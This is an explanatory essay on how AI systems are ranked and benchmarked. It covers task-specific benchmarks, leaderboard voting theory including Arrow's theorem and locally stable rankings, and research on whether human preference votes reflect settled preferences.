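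At least three curators work on each task and must agree at every step. They list criteria based on what the user asks for and what the user would reasonably expect without saying so, such as advice on preparing for cold weather when moving from Florida to Minnesota. The curators fix these criteria, 7.6 per task on average, before any system attempts the task.

A program then checks things like arithmetic and file formats, and a language model compares the system's factual claims with the web pages it cites. The model also scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using the curators' descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5. The system passes if its weighted score reaches 85% and no part scores below 3.

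Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall, each with 42 passes out of 77. But GPT-5.6 Sol was first on tasks that involved looking things up, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied for first on those that involved producing finished documents and tools.

The results also show why a user might not want the highest-scoring system. When Huang and colleagues ran two OpenAI models in the same software, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 tasks at about ten cents each, and GPT-6 Sol passed 30 at nearly nine times the price. The shopkeeper would probably choose the cheaper model.

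*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 real paid projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each comes with the original brief, the files needed and the work the professional delivered.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first gave the evaluators a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to one overall judgment with a written justification.

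When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports the latest score, 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

An organisation can test AI systems on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The top systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. For Epoch, that score is probably more useful than its own general index, though a law firm would learn much less from the score.

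### Fewer votes in every slice

The more closely an evaluation fits one purpose, the less data it usually has. If Jung and colleagues' 135,634 votes were spread evenly over 400 topics, each topic would have about 340. Each vote compares two of 53 systems, so an average system would appear in about 13 votes per topic. If it won half of those, its true win rate on that topic could easily be anywhere between 25% and 75%.

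Jung and colleagues considered using more and narrower topics, but found that uncertainty grew each time they increased the number of topics. Some participants noticed the problem too. One dismissed a 100% win rate for the model Kimi because it was based on so few votes, and another added related topics to get a bigger sample.

EverydayBench has the same problem. In its lookup category, GPT-5.6 Sol passed nine of 16 tasks and several other systems passed eight. Claude Fable 5.1 led on planning with eight of 12 tasks, and the next best score was seven. On finished documents and tools, the top two scores were ten and nine out of 13. A user who chose a system because it led one of these categories would be relying on a difference of one task.

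Frick and colleagues' method makes up for the shortage by learning from similar prompts. In their tests on maths and Chinese-language prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one based on actual votes. But those are large categories, and the model's training data included plenty of votes on both. There can't be many Arena votes on eighteenth-century handwriting in a regional dialect, so the archivist would get a ranking based on prompts that only loosely resemble hers. She might do better to spend an afternoon testing three systems on twenty pages.

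### Judges with tastes of their own

A user who writes her own criteria will, in practice, need a language model to apply them to hundreds of answers. Jia and colleagues found that the general-purpose models they tried as judges were biased towards popular taste. In one test, GPT-4.1 picked the right answer 95.7% of the time when the criterion favoured the answer the original voter had chosen, and 89.3% when it favoured the other one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. The judges were therefore less reliable for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from a leaderboard of their own.

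The reward model that Jia and colleagues trained didn't have this problem, scoring 97.0% and 97.5% on the same two tests. It also handled mixed preferences better. When the researchers replaced some of the criteria with ones that favoured the other answer, its accuracy fell to 93.5%, while GPT-4.1's fell to 72.1%.

However, all these percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o, which also generated the criteria as guesses about why someone might prefer each answer. Nobody asked the voters for their reasons. A more convincing test would be to have people write their own criteria, rank the systems by those criteria, and check whether the same people prefer the top-ranked system's answers.

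Huang and colleagues compared their model judge with two people, who independently scored 72 parts of the work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.64, and the model's average agreement with them was 0.63. The model was therefore about as good a judge as a second person would have been, although the two people's agreement was some way short of perfect.

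### Who decides what the user meant

Unstated requirements are harder to defend. A user who plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it out might ask for a quick check of the short-term rental market there. EverydayBench's criteria require the system to check whether local rules allow such rentals. This is sensible, since her plan fails if they don't. But she may have phoned the council last week, in which case a paragraph on the rules would waste her time.

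These decisions noticeably affect the scores. Among four of the strongest agents, missed needs of this kind accounted for more than a quarter of the cases where part of the work lost marks.

Most of the curators' examples are uncontroversial. Requiring at least three people to agree filters out personal quirks, but also whatever is particular to the user. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they assess the work itself and don't try to measure a user's subjective satisfaction or unexpressed preferences. If three curators saw only "What is 15% off £240?", they would probably agree that the user wanted £204, even if the user was the pupil who wanted to learn the method.

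The Remote Labor Index has a similar gap, because its evaluators judge on behalf of a reasonable client and the actual client takes no part. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required interaction with people, although freelancers normally learn what a brief omits by talking to the client. Both evaluations therefore still rely partly on an assumed "reasonable" user, who resembles the average user this approach was meant to replace.

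Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that a reasonable client is easy to imagine, because nearly all the AI work was failing at the time. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement measured now, when the best system passes 41% of projects, would be much more informative.

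Even when everyone accepts the criteria, someone must still set the pass mark. Across 19 configurations of models and software, 32% of attempts at EverydayBench tasks passed at the official mark of 85%. At a mark of 75%, 54% would have passed, and at 95%, only 7%. The ranking of systems changed little between 75% and 90%, so the choice of mark matters less for comparing systems than for deciding whether to trust one with a job. A user who plans to edit a draft can accept a lower mark than one who will send it straight to a client.

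### Losing the common yardstick

Buyers have a practical reason to want one public score. If five suppliers bid for a hospital's contract and each sends results from a test built around a different purpose, the hospital can't compare the results. Worse, suppliers can choose the purpose that favors their system. In the example of the adviser and the shopkeeper, the makers of A and C could both truthfully advertise that their system came first.

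ISO addresses the first problem by standardising how usability is reported. ISO (2023) sets out a common format for usability reports, covering the context of use, the users' needs and the results of tests, and its intended readers include purchasers. A draft standard, ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), covers how to describe the context of use. With reports in this form, the hospital could see that one supplier had tested with specialists and another with the general public, but it still couldn't tell which system was better for its own staff.

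That would require the hospital to state its own purpose and test all five systems against it. Large organisations can do this, but it takes effort. Hong and colleagues, who evaluate AI systems professionally, say their evaluation was more work than most standard benchmarks. A village surgery has neither the time nor the expertise, so a public leaderboard may be the only evidence it has.

User-defined rankings also make it easier to justify a decision someone has already made. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose settings that reflect narrow aims, a poor understanding of the task or their organisation's biases. Their interface updates the ranking as the user changes the weights. This helps users explore, but it also lets a manager with a favourite supplier adjust the weights until that supplier comes first. A buyer could guard against this by fixing the weights before looking at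 any results.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest a compromise, a leaderboard for each type of user. For example, people who write software for multiplayer games care a lot about delay, so one set of weights might serve most of them. A leaderboard's designers could find the weights by asking these programmers how much they would pay to cut a system's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. They could also infer the weights from the systems that programmers already use, though data on usage is often private and people don't always choose with full information.

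Artificial Analysis's indexes for particular professions are a version of this idea, and they fit small buyers' needs better than a general score does. However, the weights are useful only to the extent that people within each profession want the same things. Two accountants who do the same work may disagree about whether an answer should include an explanation.

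## The case for one ranking that represents every large group of users

Suppose half of all accountants want an answer that explains the tax rule and the other half want only the figure. A leaderboard for accountants would serve one half poorly, and nobody could split it again without first noticing the division. Haghtalab and colleagues propose keeping one public ranking but changing how its operator collects and combines votes. Every large group of users should then find a system it likes near the top, even if nobody has identified the group. Readers wouldn't have to state a purpose or choose weights.

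The idea comes from elections that fill several seats at once. A town electing a council of ten can give a seat or two to a minority, which it can't do when electing a mayor. Similarly, a leaderboard has only one first place, but most readers can look at the top five or ten, and those places can include systems that smaller groups prefer.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

A simpler plan would be to rank systems by majority vote, putting A above B whenever most users prefer A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) shows how this can fail with only three people:

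| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A | B | C |
| User 2 | B | C | A |
| User 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever system is ranked first, two of the three users prefer the same other system to it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes would give all three systems the same score, so a reader would see a tie and not learn about the cycle.

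The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In longer cycles, a larger majority can prefer the same rival to the winner. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six voters and six candidates in which, whoever wins, five of the six voters prefer the same other candidate.

Cycles can also appear in benchmark results when measurements are treated as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does this with results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using six measures that include accuracy, running time and length of output. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. This criterion is easy to meet, because a cycle among any three systems on any three of the six measures counts. Still, even a single buyer who compares systems by majority vote across accuracy, speed and brevity may end up with a cycle.

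The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other way of combining rankings would avoid the trouble. He wanted a method that meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the individual users have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If every user prefers A to B, it puts A above B.
- No single user's preferences always decide the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how users rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

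Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more systems to rank. Designers can still build leaderboards, and some may be better than others, but each designer has to decide which condition to give up. Sites that collect grades instead of rankings can avoid this choice, but sites that only ask users to vote between two answers can't, because those votes don't include grades.

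### What a fitted score adds up

A Bradley-Terry leaderboard gives up the fifth condition. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies how companies train chatbots on people's votes, which also involves the Bradley-Terry formula. It considers voters who differ in ways the model has no data on, such as income. The paper proves that, with unlimited votes and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the alternatives in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

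A system's Borda count is its average share of the vote against each of its rivals. The two orders match because the best-fitting scores have to predict, for each system, the number of wins it really had. If all the systems have faced the same opponents equally often, the one with more wins needs the higher score. (Arena doesn't show all pairs equally often, but its published method gives extra weight to votes on the rarer pairs, to correct for this.)

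Suppose 60% of users rank three systems A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against B and 60% against C, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. C's average is 20%. B comes first, although most users prefer A. If the makers of C withdraw it, A moves ahead of B even though no user's preferences have changed.

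B is a defensible winner here, since nobody ranks it last. The Borda count rewards compromise, which may suit an organisation that has to give everyone the same system. But it doesn't account for how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and vote against answers about the Pell Grant, a US award for students from low-income families. After training on those votes, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. The majority has slightly less to read, but students who need the grant may miss their chance to go to college. No method that uses only comparisons can reliably correct for this, however many votes it has, because the votes don't record how strongly anyone feels.

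### Two populations with the same totals

Haghtalab and colleagues identify a further problem, which more votes of the usual kind wouldn't solve either. They describe two populations of users and six systems:

| Population | Share of users | Rankings, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | ABCDEF |
| First | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Second | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

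In the first population, the system with the earlier letter wins every match-up by 60% to 40%. The second population looks far more mixed, but all 15 match-ups have the same results. For example, A beats F by 60% to 40% because every group ranks F fourth and six of the ten groups rank A in their top three. A Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both populations the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F.

Suppose each user tries the top three systems and keeps the one she likes best. In the second population, A is the favourite of 50% of users, B of 30% and C of 20%, so everyone finds her favourite. In the first population, 60% of users find theirs, but the other 40% try only their fourth, fifth and sixth choices.

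The second group's real favourite, F, is last in the public ranking. If F moved up to second place, everyone in the first population would have their favourite in the top two.

An operator who takes one vote from each user can't know whether to do this, because the operator sees only the totals. Asking each user one more question would settle it, because everyone who prefers F to A also prefers E to B in the first population, while nobody holds both preferences in the second. So the proposal needs multiple votes linked to the same user, as well as a different formula.

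### One place for every group of one in k

Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking to be locally stable, which means that for every k, no more than one user in k prefers the same lower-ranked system to all of the top k. For example, no more than a third of users may prefer the same lower-ranked system to all of the top three.

In the first population, the top three are A, B and C, and 40% of users prefer F to all of them. The limit for a top three is one third, so the ranking fails. It also fails for the top four, where the limit is 25%, and the top five, where it is 20%. In the second population, nobody prefers any other option to all of A, B and C, so the same top three pass.

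The condition comes from *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017), which proposes it, with a slightly different threshold, for committees meant to represent voters in proportion. If 300 voters fill three seats, 100 of them have a fair claim to one seat, so they have a grievance if they all prefer the same unelected candidate to everyone elected.

For some electorates, no choice of systems can satisfy every large group of users. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) shows this with two majority cycles. Half the users like one family of systems best, the other half like another family best, and the preferences within each half form a cycle. Any top three contains at most one system from one of the families. If that family's cycle has three systems, two thirds of its supporters, or a third of all users, prefer another member of the family to anything in the top three.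 With six systems in each cycle, the share rises to five sixths of the supporters, or about 42% of all users. Longer cycles bring the share of all users arbitrarily close to half.

Researchers therefore settle for approximate stability, which allows a larger dissatisfied group. The third column below extends the argument from cycles. The last column comes from a formula that Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) proved in *A Few Good Choices* for any number of voters and candidates.

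| Places at the top | Limit under local stability | Share some electorates make unavoidable | Limit that a good choice can always meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | just under 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 20% | just under 33% | 47% |
| 10 | 10% | just under 18% | 30% |

So it is always possible to choose five systems such that no majority of users prefers any one other system to all five. Charikar and colleagues had needed six, and they conjecture that the true limits are those in the third column. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026) confirmed the conjecture by computer in *MILP the Gap* for elections with up to eight candidates.

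These are worst cases, and real users may be very different. Long cycles in which each half of the public is perfectly balanced would be unlikely. But the table shows that no one can guarantee a leaderboard will be locally stable before knowing who its voters are.

### How the algorithm fills the places

To choose the systems, Haghtalab and colleagues adapted a procedure from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019). That procedure needs every voter's complete ranking, which no leaderboard has, so they replaced the rankings with a limited number of comparisons by a sample of users. Leaving out small allowances for error, filling eight places works like this:

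1. The algorithm starts with half the places. It computes a stable lottery, a list of possible foursomes with a probability for each. The probabilities ensure that, whichever single system a critic names, on average no more than about a quarter of users prefer it to all four of the systems drawn. Such a lottery exists even when no single foursome would pass the test.
2. It then chooses one foursome from the list. Sampled users compare each candidate foursome with others drawn from the lottery. A user counts as satisfied if her favourite in the foursome is at least as good, in her eyes, as her favourite in a quarter or more of the draws. The algorithm takes the foursome that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied, and at least one foursome always leaves no more than about a quarter of them.
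3. It sets the satisfied users aside and repeats the first two steps for everyone else, with two places to fill, then one, then one more.
4. The systems chosen in all the rounds make up the top eight.

Each round serves smaller groups than the one before. It fills half the remaining places and leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied, so the number of places per unsatisfied user roughly doubles.

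The guarantee comes from adding the bounds for each round. With k places, the users satisfied in the first round include at most a share of 8/k who still prefer a given outsider. The second round adds at most 4/k, the third 2/k, and so on, for a total of at most 16/k. The limit for local stability is 1/k, so the result is within a factor of about 16.

A factor of 16 makes the guarantee no help for a list of normal length. With 16 places, it allows all users to prefer the same outsider, and with 32 places it allows half of them to. Sampling errors raise the factor to between 19 and 39 in the two settings that Haghtalab and colleagues work out. The number of comparisons each user has to make grows roughly in proportion to k and also depends on the precision required. Each user has to make about 25 times as many comparisons in the tighter of those settings as in the looser one.

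A full ranking needs another step, because the best eight systems may not include the best four. One method chooses groups of one, two, four, eight and so on separately, then lists each group's new members below the previous ones. This multiplies the factor by four, so the proof doesn't cover the top 64 places. A second method adds one system at a time, choosing each for the users the list has not yet satisfied, but it has no comparable guarantee.

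Later work has lowered the factor for a single group from 16 to 9.82 (Charikar and colleagues) and then to about 4.91 (Zilberstein and colleagues). These results also assume that each voter supplies a complete ranking, so the case for using the method to produce a top ten from comparisons depends on how well it performs in tests.

### A trial with simulated Arena users

Haghtalab and colleagues ran their algorithms on a simulated population. They couldn't use Arena's existing votes, because the algorithms choose which pair to show a user next based on her previous answers. They took the top 20 systems in an Arena dataset and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and made one group of imaginary users for each category. Each group's size matched the category's share of the votes. Its members ranked the systems as Arena's voters had in that category, with some random shuffling so that their rankings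 differed.

With light shuffling, the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking failed local stability at cut-offs of four and five places. With moderate shuffling it failed only at five, and with heavy shuffling it passed at every cut-off, because no large group still wanted the same thing. Both new ranking methods passed at every cut-off and every level of shuffling. The one without the guarantee did slightly better.

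This result supports the methods, which performed much better than the proofs guarantee, but it is weaker evidence that Arena's ranking serves users poorly. The simulated groups come from prompt categories, so the experiment assumes that people divide by the kind of question they ask and largely agree within each kind.

The published rankings also suggest that little was at stake. In the two largest categories, which together had 30% of the simulated users, the favourite was a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Bradley-Terry ranking put the preview sixth, so a little under 30% of users probably preferred it to all of the top five, well over the limit of 20%. But the system in first place was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, a later version of the preview. Under local stability, the users who preferred the preview count the same as the 40% in the six-system example, who found only systems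 they disliked.

Haghtalab and colleagues call the single score "simple and effective in many settings" in their summary for general readers. How often a real leaderboard fails badly depends on how much its users disagree.

### More votes from each person

With the first method, the simulated users made more comparisons than real users usually do. One run used 39,080 of them to rank the 20 systems, and half made 24 comparisons or more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that only 115 of the 13,383 users in an Arena dataset had cast 25 votes or more. The one-at-a-time method is more realistic because half of its users made five comparisons or fewer, but it needed 74,150 users, one of whom had to make 45 comparisons.

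An operator could pay a panel of volunteers to answer more questions, but the volunteers might not want what the site's ordinary visitors want. Haghtalab and colleagues leave for future work the problem of using existing votes, which vary in number from person to person.

They also assume that each user is consistent. A user who prefers system A to system B once will always prefer it, whatever she asks and however the two systems answer that day. They defend this assumption by saying that a "user" in the mathematics can stand for a person doing a particular task, whose preferences are steadier than the person's overall. An accountant checking a tax rule would be one user, and the same accountant planning a holiday would be another.

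Counting one person as a separate user for each task makes the assumption more believable but worsens the shortage of votes. If the accountant votes three times on tax and twice on holidays, the operator has one user with three votes and another with two, instead of a single user with five. The operator also has to recognise when she changes task. Haghtalab and colleagues accept that preferences may vary with the prompt and with random differences between responses, and leave both for later research. Some voters may have no settled preference even within one task, in which case asking them more often wouldn't help.

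### Reading the list

Local stability protects only groups larger than one in k voters, so a group's protection depends on how far down the list people read. At k = 1 the limit is 100%, so any system can take first place. If Portuguese-speaking nurses make up 3% of voters, the condition guarantees them nothing until the 34th place. A group's size is also measured by its share of the people who vote on the site, so a large profession whose members keep their work confidential would count as a small group.

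The condition also doesn't guarantee a very large group more than one system it likes. Haghtalab and colleagues considered a stricter rule that gives a group places in the top k in proportion to its size if its members all prefer the same set of systems to all others. They proved that even users' rankings of every set of k systems wouldn't be enough to check whether a leaderboard's top k follows this rule. Two populations can give identical answers about every set of k systems and still have different favourites among k + 1.

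Readers could also easily miss that a high place in this ranking does not mean most users prefer that system to the ones below it. In the first six-system population, A, F, B, C, D, E is a locally stable order. F is second because 40% of users like it best, yet it loses to every other system by 60 to 40, and the other 60% of users like it least. If one of them finds A too expensive and takes the next system on the list, she gets the one she likes least. An operator would do better to present the top few as a shortlist, with a note on who tends to prefer each. Other researchers favor publishing a small set of rankings instead of one.

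The shortlist doesn't show a reader which of its systems suits her. Haghtalab and colleagues suppose that she tries the top three and keeps the one she likes. This is reasonable for the accountants, who can each put the same tax question to three systems. Those who want explanations will soon choose a different system from those who want just the figure. The shortlist is less helpful to a hospital that has to buy one system for all its staff. A list designed to include everyone's favourite near the top doesn't show which system most of them could work with. The compromise picked by a Borda count may be a better guide to that.

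## The case that many recorded preferences are not settled preferences

A shortlist, a Borda count and a set of personal weights all treat a vote as evidence that somebody wants something. Suppose again that A beats B in 64% of votes. Every user might lean towards A, or 36% of users might prefer B. Or 28% of users might always choose A while the other 72% have no preference and pick at random. Half of that 72% would choose B, which accounts for all of B's votes. In that case, an operator who moved B up the list to represent its voters would not be reflecting any user's preference.

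Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether people's responses are settled preferences before choosing a rule for combining votes. They focus on training chatbots on people's ratings, but extend the argument to benchmarks and any other evaluation that relies on human judgment. In their view, researchers have spent years improving the rules and have hardly asked whether the responses are preferences at all. The argument draws on older research into opinion polls and gambling.

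### People who answer without an opinion

The American political scientist Philip Converse published the classic study of opinion polls in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

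Converse found that respondents' 1958 answers predicted their 1960 answers no better than their 1956 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. On whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, the answers almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which a small group held a fixed view and everyone else answered at random. Converse put the small group at less than 20% of the electorate.

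Badly written questions could also produce unsteady answers. To check for this, Converse looked at people who had shown a particular interest in a subject elsewhere in the interview. They answered questions about it much more steadily, which suggests that the questions worked for people who cared about the subject.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Arena's voters may be doing something similar when they pick a winner from near-identical replies to a greeting, even though they could declare a tie.

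### Preferences formed while answering

People can also care about a question and still have no answer ready. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how the researchers asked about them. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets:

- a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
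- a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets win nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did so.

When people choose between bets, they think mostly about the chance of winning. When they set a price, they seem to start from the size of the prize and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. Which bet the casino players preferred therefore depended on the question, and neither question is a better measure of what they really wanted.

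The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed 13 possible objections, ran new experiments to address them, and to their surprise found the same reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Voters on Arena and compar:IA face no penalty for contradicting themselves, and probably won't notice when they do.

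Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference on the spot instead of reading it off a "master list" in their heads. He applies this to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those between jobs or surgical treatments. Someone choosing between two long answers about a career change could well be constructing a preference, but someone choosing between a right and a wrong price for a discounted coat is not.

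### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds, which need different treatment. Most of their examples come from PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored AI systems' answers out of 100.

One PRISM rater saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would produce those scores, so they called this a non-attitude. To detect non-attitudes, they recommend showing people the same item again on a later occasion, then dropping the unstable responses or giving them less weight.

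A constructed preference contains more information. Another rater scored the same chatbot answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer was neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which of these came to mind. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question in different words. If the judgment changes, they should improve the question, for example by asking for separate scores on accuracy and balance. Slovic quotes similar advice for designers of environmental surveys, who should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

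Measurement artefacts come from faults in the rating process. In one case, a system repeated the user's question back, and the same rater scored this 1 and 47. A score of 1 is fair for a complete failure, but 47 suggests that the rater hadn't read the answer. Warning signs include scores that make no sense for the content and choices that change when the two answers swap places on the screen. The remedy is to fix the task or screen out careless raters.

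A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under new wording, fits the person's related views and predicts what she does. The pupil would show one if she kept choosing the worked hint, whichever side of the screen it was on. Ghafouri and colleagues would use responses like these directly, and they think methods for representing different groups are suited to them. They also allow for real views that have not yet settled. For example, one rater gave two scores, 63 and 85, for a chatbot's agreement with a political statement, which Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to ambivalence.

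Repeat tests don't detect when raters interpret the same question differently. Suppose a company asks people which answer is more "helpful". One rater takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Each applies her own meaning every time, so all three pass a repeat test even though they are answering different questions. Researchers can detect this by interviewing the raters, or by checking statistically whether groups that agree on related items diverge on this one. Ghafouri and colleagues would then rewrite the question, because a personalised system built on these answers would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

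On a voting site that lets each voter decide what "better" means, though, the operator may want to record the same pattern. If the shopper takes "better" to mean quick and the pupil takes it to mean instructive, both have understood the question and want different things.

### What the repeats in PRISM show

PRISM was not designed as a repeat test, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for accidental repeats. Using a text-similarity program, they found 683 pairs of near-repeats scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%). Nearly all of the 136 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and only 44 had the same prompt, answer and AI system.

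The 44 exact repeats had scores 35 points apart on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them as follows:

| Kind of response | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

The table covers only 44 cases, all included because their scores disagreed, so its 57% figure for non-attitudes does not apply to ratings in general. In the wider set of near-repeats, four in five pairs had scores less than 15 points apart.

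The researchers also classified the cases by hand, without asking the raters why their scores had changed. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from their own view that nobody has real preferences about small talk, though Ghafouri and colleagues take it as a sign that their categories are meaningful. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

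They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts she rated. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because similar prompts can receive different answers, and a person who scores a good answer 15 points above a poor one is not being inconsistent.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On those pairs, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

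In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms". The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but someone who knows little about reactors might mistake the second for an engineering question. Large gaps were much rarer, at 5%, for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

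Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average harm ratings by about 13 points. These are large effects, but "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

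Prompts within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose a rater gives 90 to a request for a stranger's medical records and 10 to a question about choosing a password. Both concern privacy, but her scores are far apart because she can tell a serious request from a harmless one. A rater who gave every privacy prompt 95 would look more consistent. Scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary, which may partly explain why the raters with low ratios also gave higher harm ratings.

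The 13-point figure is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The choice of raters therefore affects the verdicts, but the experiment doesn't show that the more consistent half were right. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve the systems trained on their ratings is still an open question.

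### Asking again after three days

A better test for leaderboards is to have people repeat the same pairwise comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, with one answer in each pair written using stored information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Of the 75 comparisons in which they had first preferred one answer, they preferred the same answer again in 51 (68%).

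| Original choice | Same side three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than most paid raters. But with only ten of them, the gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. The scale also included "about the same", so someone who moved there from "slightly better" counts as having changed sides, even though her opinion barely changed.

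The result worried the researchers, so they tested their models only on "much better" choices, which made up 291 of the 821 judgments they had kept. A leaderboard that did this would lose many of the votes that separate its leading systems, because most voters probably have only a slight preference between two similarly good answers.

A larger study found steadier choices, though on a different subject. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, sometimes with the patients on opposite sides of the screen. On average, participants chose the patient they favoured overall about 99% of the time for three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial ones.

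This measure gives higher numbers than the three-day test, because someone who favours one patient 87% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). But the participants were not guessing, since a person who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59% on this measure.

In one controversial pair that is especially relevant to leaderboards, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and the second 20, but the first had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. Responses split 53% to 47%, but individuals kept to the same patient 86% of the time on average, so the split mostly reflected disagreement between people with fairly steady views rather than a lack of real opinions.

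In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected.

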